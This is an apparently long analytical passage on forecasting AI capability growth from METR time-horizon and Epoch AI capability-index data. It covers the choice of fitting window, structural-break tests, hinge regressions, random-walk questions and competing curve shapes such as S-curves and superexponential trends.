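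The 2023 and 2024 windows may also include some easier growth, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The first GPT-4 scored 3.5 minutes, and the rise from there to 30 minutes accounts for 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. That can't explain the whole speed-up, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past this range at 60 minutes in February 2025, and the growth from there to Opus 4.5 nine months later implies a doubling time of about 113 days.

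### Which rate to extend

The choice of window was already the largest source of disagreement in METR's first paper. Kwa and colleagues tested how far the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks moved under several kinds of noise, with 10,000 random changes to the data for each. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, multiplied the human task times by random errors, and varied the weighting and other settings of the fit. Together, these changes gave an 80% interval about two years wide. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the date about two and a half years earlier, more than the width of that interval.

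They had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested on six models in the paper's first version and seven in a later one, both close to Pesaran and Timmermann's minimum for a straight line. They also had reason to trust the long window, because the 2023–2025 trend, fitted without the very short tasks and extended backwards, agreed with the trend since 2019.

The January 2026 figures no longer pass a rough version of that check. Extending the 131-day doubling trend back four years from the first GPT-4 gives a horizon of about a tenth of a second, but GPT-2 scored two seconds. The interval for the post-2023 doubling time, 107 to 161 days, also excludes the long-run estimate of 196 days. One rate no longer describes both periods well, though this doesn't prove that growth changed in 2023, because the early scores come from the old suite and the interval leaves out scatter between models.

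Forecasters in early 2026 therefore had to decide which rate would continue. Cotra estimated in January that the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, more than the 7, 8 and 10 or so implied by the three trends in the table. She concluded from this one result that she had been too cautious. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, and growth at 110 days per doubling would bring it to about 35 by the end of December, still inside her original range.

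The argument was partly about causes. Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth since 2024 might come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. That training could keep improving models quickly, or it could produce a one-time gain from easy improvements. Those who expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 argued that developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it used a large share, the growth of their total computing power would limit how fast it could expand.

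If the old slope returned after a temporary speedup, horizons would grow at the old rate from a higher level. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave them about ten times longer than the old rate would have. A forecaster who expects the slower slope to return should therefore extend it from the current frontier, not from the line fitted to data since 2019.

Automation of AI research could instead speed up progress. Kwa and colleagues thought it would probably become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. Newsroom America describes a METR study from November 2026 suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, even a fit to the most recent window could underestimate future progress. Changing the window length can't resolve this, because every fit assumes that the causes of progress within the window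 will continue until the target date.

The long window has had one real test against a short one. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the long-run doubling time of 207 days implies 13 hours by 20 November 2026, while Kwa and colleagues' 143 days, fitted to 2024 models alone, implies 31 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours, so the short window did much better that time, although the 2024 fit did worst when started from Opus 4.5. Both comparisons end at the same measurement, so they count for little more than one trial. They favour a doubling time between the extremes, and I would put more weight on the 2023 window than on either of the others.

 

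### Choosing the start after seeing the data

The standard error of a slope assumes that the forecaster chose the window before seeing the data. Usually the forecaster has already looked at the chart, and a start date that gives a striking result is easy to justify afterwards.

The earlier invented series grows steadily at three doublings a year. A forecaster fits windows of six years, three years and eighteen months to it and keeps the fastest slope. On average the reported slope will be 3.2, although growth never changed. The bias comes almost entirely from the shortest window, because its slope varies most and so is most often selected when it is too high. The forecaster will still report the ordinary interval for the chosen window, with no allowance for the two discarded fits.

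Picking the start by eye has a similar effect. A trend seems to bend upwards just after a disappointing model, so people tend to start the new fit at that model, where its score has high leverage. In the eighteen-month window, a first score half a doubling too low raises the slope from 3.0 to 3.3 and shortens the doubling time from 122 days to 111.

The extreme case is a window with two points. In early 2026 the newsletter writer akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, derived a local doubling time of 49 days from GPT-5.2, at 394 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 56 days later, at 870 minutes. A line through two points has no residuals, so the fit can't show how noisy the scores are. With a typical error of half a doubling per score, the estimated slope of 7.5 doublings a year has a standard error of 4.6. Lowering the second score by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to 68 days. The writer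 treated the jump as support for a steadily accelerating trend, which projected 60 hours for July 2026. Four months after that date, METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours.

Publishing results for several start years, as METR did, shows readers how much the results depend on that choice. A forecaster can also commit to a rule before the next scores arrive, such as always using the latest three years, and then judge the rule by its forecasting record. A start date tied to an outside event, such as the arrival of reasoning models, is safer than one chosen by looking at the scores, but only if the forecaster would have chosen the same event had the scores looked different. When the date has to come from the data, the test for a break has to account for every date the forecaster tried.

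## Testing for a break and dating it

A broken trend always fits the data at least as well as a single line, because it has more parameters. A break test estimates how much of the improvement could be due to chance. This amount depends heavily on whether the forecaster picked the break date before looking at the scores.

Record scores on Epoch AI's ECI can serve as an example for all the tests. In December 2025, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 by including older models with scores on as few as three benchmarks. The extended index covered 149 models, and 17 of them set a record on release, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104 points to Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. A single straight line fitted to the 17 records rises by 10.9 points a year and has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 236.9.

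### A date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all n points, then separate lines to the points before the date (A) and after it (B), and computes

F = [(RSS − RSS_A − RSS_B) / k] / [(RSS_A + RSS_B) / (n − 2k)]

where k is the number of parameters in each line, two for a straight line. The top of the fraction is the improvement per added parameter, and the bottom estimates the variance of the noise. If the trend never changed and the errors are independent and equally variable throughout, F is usually near 1, and a textbook table gives the chance of a larger value.

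One possible break date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. The nine earlier records rise by 8.3 points a year, with an RSS of 122.9. The eight records from that day onwards rise by 13.5 points a year, with an RSS of 10.1. The combined RSS is 133.0, which is 103.9 lower than for a single line through all the records, so F is (103.9/2)/(133.0/13), or 5.1. Without a break, an F at least that large would occur about 2.3% of the time.

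A Chow test responds to both level shifts and slope changes. Here the two lines are 4.7 points apart on the chosen date, so both contribute to the result. A steady trend doesn't distort the test, because the fitted lines account for it, but unequal noise does. The records before September 2024 scatter around their line with about ten times the variance of the later ones, and the test pools the two into a single variance estimate. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, which have very wide error ranges.

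The larger problem is that nobody fixed this date in advance, and analysts test September 2024 because scores seemed to rise faster around then. Economists had the same difficulty with the 1970s oil shock, which they knew as a turning point because they had already seen output slow after it.

### Searching every date

Richard Quandt proposed the obvious remedy in 1960, which is to compute F for every possible date and keep the largest value, known as the sup-F. The largest of many tries is high even when nothing changed, so the threshold has to rise. Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds in 1993, and the test now carries both names. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gave more accurate values from 100,000 simulations. Those for a single changing parameter are:

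| Dates searched | Exceeded 5% of the time | Exceeded 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One date, at the midpoint | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 70% of the sample | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 13.17 |

The search leaves out both ends of the series because a line can fit two or three points almost perfectly by chance. Most of the increase comes from searching at all, and widening the search range adds little.

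When level and slope can both change, the thresholds apply to 2F. The 5% critical value rises from about 6 for a single date to 12.17 for a search over the middle 80% of the sample. The September 2024 test gives a 2F of 10.2, which is significant for a date fixed in advance but would not be if a search had picked the date.

These thresholds are only a rough guide for capability trends. Hansen (2012) points out in *Structural Breaks* that Andrews assumed explanatory variables whose average and spread stay the same over time. Release dates violate this assumption because they only increase. The thresholds also assume a very large sample. With 17 points and three fitted parameters, the ordinary 5% threshold for testing a single date is 4.60, about a fifth above the large-sample value of 3.84, and the search thresholds are presumably higher too.

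O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds also work poorly when the noise changes in size or the explanatory variables are highly persistent. They recommend a "wild bootstrap". In its simplest form, the forecaster fits the trend without a break, flips the sign of each residual at random to make an artificial series, and repeats the whole search on it. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial series with a larger sup-F than the real one. This method preserves the size of the noise at each date, which suits a series like the ECI. But flipping signs independently destroys any dependence between neighbouring errors.

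### More than one break

Capability growth may have changed more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's procedure, published in 1998, looks for several breaks in turn:

1. Choose a minimum distance between breaks and a maximum number of them.
2. For each number of breaks, find the set of dates with the lowest total RSS.
3. Run the sup-F test for one break against none.
4. If it finds one, split the series at the best single date and run the test inside each part. The larger result is the test for a second break, with a higher threshold because it is the better of two tries.
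5. Continue until the test finds no further break.

Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, explains why this works less well for trends than for level shifts. Bai and Perron's theory excludes trending variables, and their fast search method fits each segment separately, so it can't handle segments that must meet at the break. Also, if a series has two slope changes but the forecaster allows only one, the estimated date may be wrong however much data there is, whereas with two level shifts it would converge to one of the true dates.

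Doornik also simulated series of 60 observations with two slope changes. The proposed test found the second break 98% of the time when errors were independent, 39% when half of each error carried over to the next observation, and 11% when all of it did. In a much shorter series of 17 records, Pesaran and Timmermann's minimum of four to six models per segment would allow only two to four segments, with hardly any data to test them. Finding only one break in a capability series is therefore weak evidence that there was only one.

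### A hinge in the ECI

Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis allowed one break and required the two segments to meet. Statisticians call this a hinge regression:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − c)

The last term is zero until the break date c and then grows steadily, so the slope is b before the break and b + d after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of c, about four per day, leaving out the first and last tenth of the dates. For each value, it fitted a, b and d by least squares, then kept the date with the lowest RSS.

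The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, the day before GPT-4 Turbo set a new record. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after, 1.85 times as steep. In an earlier version, Epoch AI had fitted the second segment separately and then moved it to meet the first. Fitting both segments together shifted the date by one day.

To decide whether the hinge was worth its extra parameters, Epoch AI used two scores that penalise complexity. For n points and k parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

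AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Lower is better for both. The hinge has four parameters because the date counts as one.

| | Parameters | RSS | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 236.9 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge | 4 | 138.3 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC to a Bayes factor of 5.7. A forecaster who initially thought the two models equally likely would favour the hinge by almost 6 to 1, while one who started at 4 to 1 against a break would favour it by only 1.4 to 1.

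The same figures give an F statistic. The AIC gap is 5.2, and the hinge paid an extra penalty of 4, so n ln(RSS) fell by 9.2. Dividing by 17 and taking the exponential gives an RSS ratio of about 1.72. Only one slope was added at the chosen date, and 14 degrees of freedom remain (17 points minus three fitted parameters), so

F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 ≈ 10

If Epoch AI had fixed the break date in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. But it searched for the date across roughly the middle 80% of the sample, and for a search that wide, Andrews's 5% and 1% thresholds are 9.11 and 12.59. An F of 10 is just above the 5% threshold, so the p-value is closer to 0.03.

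Two corrections to that figure work in opposite directions. Raising the 5% threshold by a fifth for the small sample gives 10.9, which the result would narrowly miss. But moving a hinge by a few weeks barely changes the fit, so 5,000 candidate dates amount to only a few separate tries. Doornik's approximation for hinges gives a 5% threshold of 6.3 in a very large sample and 7.5 for 60 observations, the smallest size used to fit the formula. The 1% threshold for 60 observations is 11.4. The ECI break therefore probably passes a 5% test but not a 1% test, if the errors are independent.

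BIC is more lenient than either threshold. With 17 points, it selects a hinge when F exceeds about 5.5, and AIC selects one when F exceeds 3.7. By Doornik's formula for 60 observations, a search through data with no break would produce an F above 5.5 roughly one time in eight. The standard small-sample correction to AIC would cut the hinge's lead from 5.2 to 2.7.

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 frontier points with replacement 2,000 times. The hinge beat the single line on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages are not probabilities that the break is real, because if the original points lined up like a break by chance, most of the samples would too. A typical sample contains 11 of the 17 models, some of them more than once.

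A few early models have a large effect on the fit. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for three-quarters of the hinge's RSS. Leaving out the four records from before 2023 raises F to about 40, and the slope after the break is still 16 points a year. But then almost all the evidence for slower growth before the break comes from GPT-4. A line through the 12 later records, extended back to March 2023, gives 112 points, but GPT-4 scored 126 (error range 115 to 133). Growth looks slow before 2024 largely because GPT-4 was so far ahead and nobody beat it for almost a year.

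### A broken trend or a random walk

All these p-values depend on the assumption that a model's distance from the trend is unrelated to the next model's distance. If each error carries over completely and a new one is added to it, the series is a random walk around its average growth. Economists call this having a unit root.

If errors fade, models released a year after one that scores 5 points above the trend line should be back near the line. In a random walk, the 5-point lead is permanent, and the forecast should start from the latest score. Uncertainty also accumulates, so if each new record adds an independent error of 2 points, the typical error after 12 records is 6.9 points.

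An ignored break can make a stable trend look like a random walk. The invented series whose growth doubled partway through has no noise, but a single line fitted to it leaves two points above the line, then four below, then two above. Each residual tends to resemble the one before, which is the pattern that random-walk tests are designed to detect. The 17 ECI records show the same effect, with a correlation between successive residuals of 0.47 around the single line and 0.23 around the hinge.

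When Perron (1989) published *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, most economists thought that US output and similar series were random walks, so that a recession lowered the economy's path permanently. Perron proved that if a series fluctuates stably around a trend with a break, the standard tests can't reject a random walk even with unlimited data. He then allowed for a drop in level after the 1929 crash in a set of long annual series, and for a flatter trend after 1973 in quarterly output. With these breaks included, he rejected the random walk for most of the series, and only the crash and the oil shock seemed to have had permanent effects.

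Critics objected to how Perron chose the break dates. Correia (2016), in *Simple and Robust Tests of the Quadratic Break Trend Hypothesis*, reports Lawrence Christiano's argument that a researcher should always estimate the date, since picking one from known history is a form of data mining. Later studies that allowed for the search for a break date found more support for random walks than Perron had.

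Conversely, a random walk can be mistaken for a trend with a break because it wanders. Doornik measured how often a sup-F test for a hinge falsely detected a break in series of 100 observations, where the intended rate was 5%.

| Share of each error that carries over | Ordinary sup-F | Doornik's test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% |
| Half | 41% | 6% |
| Nine-tenths | 91% | 3% |
| All | 98% | 11% |

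Doornik's test computes two statistics and keeps the larger. One adjusts the ordinary test for the estimated carry-over. The other tests for a break in the changes from one observation to the next. In these changes, the errors of a random walk are independent and a slope change appears as a level shift. *Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* takes a similar approach but uses a weighted average of the two kinds of test.

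It is unclear which row applies to the ECI. The correlation of 0.23 around the hinge has a standard error of about 0.24, so the data are consistent with a carry-over of either zero or one half. If it is one half, an ordinary search would find a break in many series that have none. There is some reason to expect dependence in the frontier series, because a model that sets a record by luck keeps the next few models out.

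### How precisely the ECI dates its break

To date the break, Epoch AI resampled the whole set of models, rebuilding the frontier and refitting the hinge each time. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the early slope, 13 to 18 for the later slope, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the early one. The interval for the break date spanned 17 months, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

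Refitting the 17 published records with the hinge at other dates shows which ones the data favour:

| Hinge placed on | F | How many times less likely than 8 April |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2023 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 1 July 2023 | 3.4 | 15 |
| 1 January 2024 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 8 April 2024 | 10.0 | – |
| 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | 6.9 | 3 |
| 17 December 2024 (o1) | 4.4 | 10 |

A common rule for a 90% interval keeps every date that is at least about a quarter as likely as the best one. It would exclude the first half of 2023 and include the release of o1-preview, while Epoch AI's interval does the opposite. Epoch AI's interval probably includes the early dates because some of its samples lack most of the models from before 2023. No model set a record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so if GPT-4 is the only earlier point in a sample, a hinge fits equally well anywhere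 in that gap.

Requiring the segments to meet can also make the estimated break date too early. If scores jump and start rising faster at the same moment, the lines fitted before and after it cross at an earlier date, which pulls the hinge back. By September 2026, Epoch AI was fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models. These trends cross in February 2024 and are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, so a jump and a speed-up that September would produce a hinge in roughly early 2024.

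The December data also seem to contain a dating error. They list Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with 132 points and a date of May 2024, while Epoch AI's later table has a May version with 127 points and a September version with 133. With the May score corrected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes the next record holder, in June. The best break moves to about 10 May 2024 and F rises to 12, so the correction strengthens the case for a break but barely changes its date.

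Uncertainty about the break date has little effect on the forecast. The slope after the break is 14.9 points a year if the hinge is on 1 January 2024, 15.5 if it is on 8 April and 16.8 if it is on 12 September. At these rates, a gain of 15 points would take between 10.7 and 12.1 months.

### When METR's trend changed

Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons, using scores from METR's first task suite, and placed the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. The 14 record horizons in Epoch AI's table reproduce both figures and give an F of about 10, similar to the F for the ECI. But without Claude Opus 4.5, the last point in the series, F at the October date falls to about 5, which is below even the more lenient search thresholds.

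Two independent analysts found an earlier break. One dated it to February or March 2024. The other dated it to March for the usual time horizon and April for a stricter version that requires an 80% chance of success. Both used AIC or BIC to compare the broken trend with a single line, and these scores favour breaks too readily in short series.

The different task suites may explain part of the gap. METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 removed almost all the growth between GPT-4's March and November 2023 versions and raised the scores of the 2025 models. A fit to the newer scores should therefore put the break earlier, closer to early 2024, even though the models are the same.

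The first analyst also removed a random fifth of the data points several thousand times, refitting the trend each time. The middle half of the estimated break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, with a median in late April. The 5th percentile was the start of January 2023 and the 95th was 11 May 2024. The latest quarter of the estimates fell within a few days just before GPT-4o's release on 13 May. Estimates often bunch like this when there are few data points, because the best-fitting break tends to fall near one of them.

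This interval is about 16 months long, which is probably too short. Any two refits share at least three-fifths of their data, so the results vary less than they would across fresh samples. For well-behaved estimates, the standard correction after removing a fifth of the data is to double the spread. Break dates are not especially well behaved, but the correction roughly indicates how much the raw percentiles understate the uncertainty.

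### What caused the speed-up

The analyst who found the February or March break considered several causes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, came too early, since OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT by January 2022. The first reasoning model appeared only in September 2024, when several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. A secret technique seemed unlikely to stay secret for so long. The analyst still considered reasoning the best explanation, particularly after fitting separate lines to models with and without it.

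Others proposed reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that has to pass tests. This can improve a model without making it write long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for an ordinary model, and some people suspected at the time that it had been trained this way. GRPO, a widely used method for this training, also became public in 2024. A third proposal was better data. From about mid-2023, developers were filtering their training text more carefully and adding more software engineering, which METR's tasks mostly measure.

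The estimated dates don't distinguish between these causes. Epoch AI's 17-month interval for the break in the ECI includes the improvements in data, the publication of GRPO and the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The interval ends 24 days before the release of o1-preview, but in the full data a hinge at that release is still about a third as likely as one at the best-fitting date. Someone who initially thought reasoning models were four times as likely to be the cause as anything that happened in April would still lean slightly towards reasoning models.

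Even an exact break date would leave the cause uncertain, because the series records when companies released models, not when they trained them. A new training method takes months of development to affect record scores, while a change to the limit on a model's thinking time can affect them at once. A break in April 2024 could therefore reflect a change in training during 2023. Gradual causes are even harder to date. If developers steadily increased reinforcement learning, the effect might not exceed the noise until well after the increase began.

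The expected date can be wrong too. Correia describes a study by Antonio Montañés of a Spanish economic series. Montañés expected a break in 1986, when Spain joined the European Community, but it came a year earlier. A researcher who finds a date first and then looks for a nearby event to explain the break will usually find one, and in AI there is a plausible candidate almost every month.

Comparing models released at about the same time gives better evidence about what caused the break than its date does. If reasoning caused it, non-reasoning models should have stayed on the old trend after September 2024. Epoch AI's separate trends fit that prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

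Running one reasoning model with different limits on thinking time would isolate the effect of thinking time. One analysis of OpenAI's o1 results did roughly this and attributed most of the gain over an ordinary model to longer thinking. Reinforcement learning gave a smaller boost at equal thinking time, but it also taught the model to use the extra time.

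## A sharp break or a smooth curve

Epoch AI's hinge gives the ECI one constant slope before April 2024 and a steeper one after it. A curve that steepens slightly every month passes close to the same data points, and so does the lower part of an S-curve, but the three shapes lead to very different forecasts.

In an invented series, the time horizon doubles twice a year for three years and then four times a year. The table compares this kinked line with a quadratic curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve, both fitted to the points for years 0 to 6. All values are doublings since year 0.

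| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 56.7 |
| Logistic | 0.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 17.8 | 26.3 | 29.8 |

Up to year 6, both curves typically differ from the kinked line by about 0.3 doublings, less than the half-doubling of scatter in the earlier examples. By year 9, the quadratic's horizon is 29 times as long as the kinked line's, and the logistic's is one-thirteenth as long. Growth on the logistic curve starts to slow at its inflection point in year 5, before the data end, but noisy scores would not show it.

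Over a short period, any smooth trend looks like a level, a slope and a constant curvature. A dozen noisy scores are enough to estimate the level and slope fairly well, but the curvature only roughly. The candidate shapes differ mainly in how the curvature changes later, and the scores contain almost no information about that.

### What each shape implies for doubling times

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so that y rises by one each time the horizon doubles. The doubling time at any moment is then one divided by the slope of y.

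| Trend | Log horizon y | Doubling time | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | 1/b | Stays constant |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 1/(b + 2ct) | Keeps shrinking but never reaches zero (c > 0) |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 1/(bp(t + t₀)^(p − 1)) | Shrinks if p > 1, lengthens if p < 1 |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | (t₀ − t)²/b | Reaches zero at t₀ |
| Logistic | a + Kσ(r(t − t₀)) | 1/(Krσ(1 − σ)) | Shrinks until t₀, then lengthens |

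Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. The hyperbolic curve is the extreme case, because the horizon becomes infinite at the date t₀. The logistic curve is superexponential only until its inflection at t₀, and then flattens towards a ceiling of a + K. In the invented series, the logistic curve's doubling time falls to a minimum of 3.1 months, then rises to 6.4 months by year 9, when the quadratic curve's doubling time is down to 1.9 months.

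### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which trend shapes forecast best on four measures of capability: the ECI, the log of METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2.

The eight curves included the straight line, a line with at most one break (BIC could reject the break), the quadratic, the power law and the hyperbola. They also included an exponential, a + be^(ct), and a line with slight acceleration, a + t(b + c ln t). The last was a "reasoning split", with one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Epoch AI did not include an S-curve, and it allowed the smooth curves to speed up but not slow down.

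The test imitated real forecasting:

1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, such as January 2024 for time horizons or June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Predict all the later scores and record the errors.
3. Add one more observation to the fit and repeat.
4. Rank the curves by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon in advance, and also recorded errors for the next release and for three, nine and twelve months. It then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points by dropping one observation at a time or, for daily data, a block of 10%. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials was also counted among the "best-performing" fits. With 20 or fewer observations, a curve has to beat the winner in only one trial to qualify. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

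For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several superlinear curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not identify a precise growth rate. For WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best.

These results show that progress sped up, but not that it is still speeding up. The reasoning split has a constant slope within each group, so a forecaster who uses it for future reasoning models is extending a straight line. The split also benefits from hindsight, because no reasoning model was public at the earliest cutoffs and a forecaster at the time would have had no reason to fit reasoning models separately.

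A six-month test can't reveal much about forecasts several years ahead. Half a year after the last point in the invented series, the logistic, kinked and quadratic curves give 19.6, 20.0 and 20.6 doublings, and ordinary scatter would hide most of that difference. There were also few independent trials, because only three full six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026 and successive tests share most of their data.

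### One dataset, four shapes

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, reaches a similar conclusion from METR's individual task results. Moss's Bayesian model estimates the AI models' abilities and their trend over time together, while METR estimates them in two steps. Each task's difficulty depends on the log of the time humans take to complete it, plus a random amount because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Each AI model's ability follows the trend, also with random variation.

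Moss tried four trends for ability: linear, quadratic, power law and a saturating S-curve. To compare them, he used a score for how well each predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the predicted success rates matched the actual ones almost equally well. The dates on which the trends reach long horizons were much further apart:

| Trend | One-month horizon (mean) | 95% interval | 125-year horizon (mean) | 95% interval |
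|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches even one month. (A month here seems to mean about 730 clock hours, not 167 working hours. Using 167 would put the linear trend below one hour at the end of 2025, when the best models scored over five hours.) Going from one month to 125 years is about 10.5 doublings, which take 46 months on the linear trend and 25 on the quadratic. The gap between the two trends' dates therefore grows from 10 months at the one-month horizon to 31 months at 125 years.

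Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. His estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher suggested that adding models going back to GPT-2 would count against the more curved shapes. Moss added them, and the four scores then differed by only about three points. The longer series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later added a broken line to the comparison. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. When the broken and straight lines were combined, with weights chosen to predict held-out results, the broken line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit said this favored the broken line but was not a clear win.

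Some forecasts use the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and their results also depend on how that horizon is defined. Moss estimated that averaging over easy and hard tasks of the same length makes 80% horizons about ten times shorter than for a task of typical difficulty. This delays the 125-year date by 20 months on the linear trend and 10 months on the quadratic. METR staff doubted that the correction should be so large, and *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that METR's published 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer. The choice of curve affects the 125-year date more than the definition does.

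### The S-curve forecast and what followed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that a plateau fits METR's data as well as continued exponential growth does. Kwa and colleagues had reported that an S-curve would put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

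They fitted the curve to the horizon h itself, not its logarithm:

h = γσ(δ(t − t₀))

This choice means that the last few models almost entirely determine the fit, because a 10% error is 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a fifth of a second for GPT-2. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had minimised errors in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested all the curves on the same data used to fit them.

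The logarithm of this curve rises at the rate δ(1 − σ), which can only fall, so an S-curve in the horizon itself can't produce the acceleration seen around 2024. The curve's ceiling is γ, exactly twice the horizon at the inflection. METR's first suite measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data and scored 289 minutes on the same suite. This result alone could not rule out the curve, since METR gave a 95% interval from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes this score as part of a big jump, but calls the measurement unreliable. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, eight times the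 ceiling. When METR last changed its suite, no score in the earlier comparison rose by more than 55%, so the new tasks can't plausibly explain the difference.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model that treats reasoning as a separate technology:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve. When one technology levels off, the next can keep total growth going, so a series of S-curves can look exponential until the breakthroughs stop. The fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

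This version is harder to reject. METR's old trend, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a horizon of roughly 6 hours for June 2026. Each part can at most double after the inflection, which would keep the horizon below 24 hours. The measured horizon of 27 hours is just above that limit, and the change of suite could explain the excess. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a plateau, but an average over many months would be slow to reveal a bend that began in June. The paper had called a plateau plausible and said that it was not intended as a rigorous forecast.

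*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argues that data can rarely show a logistic curve's ceiling until they are clearly past its inflection point. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, fitting the ceiling to the data implied that AI was already close to the maximum score. The AI 2027 forecasters instead assumed a ceiling of 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. Ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 barely changed their date for AI matching that human, but with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match them.

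### The AI 2027 curve

Those forecasters belonged to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast*, one of the scenario's supporting documents, extended METR's trend to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. The group gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

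Let T be the first doubling time and q the length of each doubling as a fraction of the previous one. The first n doublings take

T(1 + q + q² + ... + q^(n − 1)) = T(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

Solving for n gives the horizon at time t, starting from H₀:

H = H₀(1 − (1 − q)t/T)^(ln 2/ln q)

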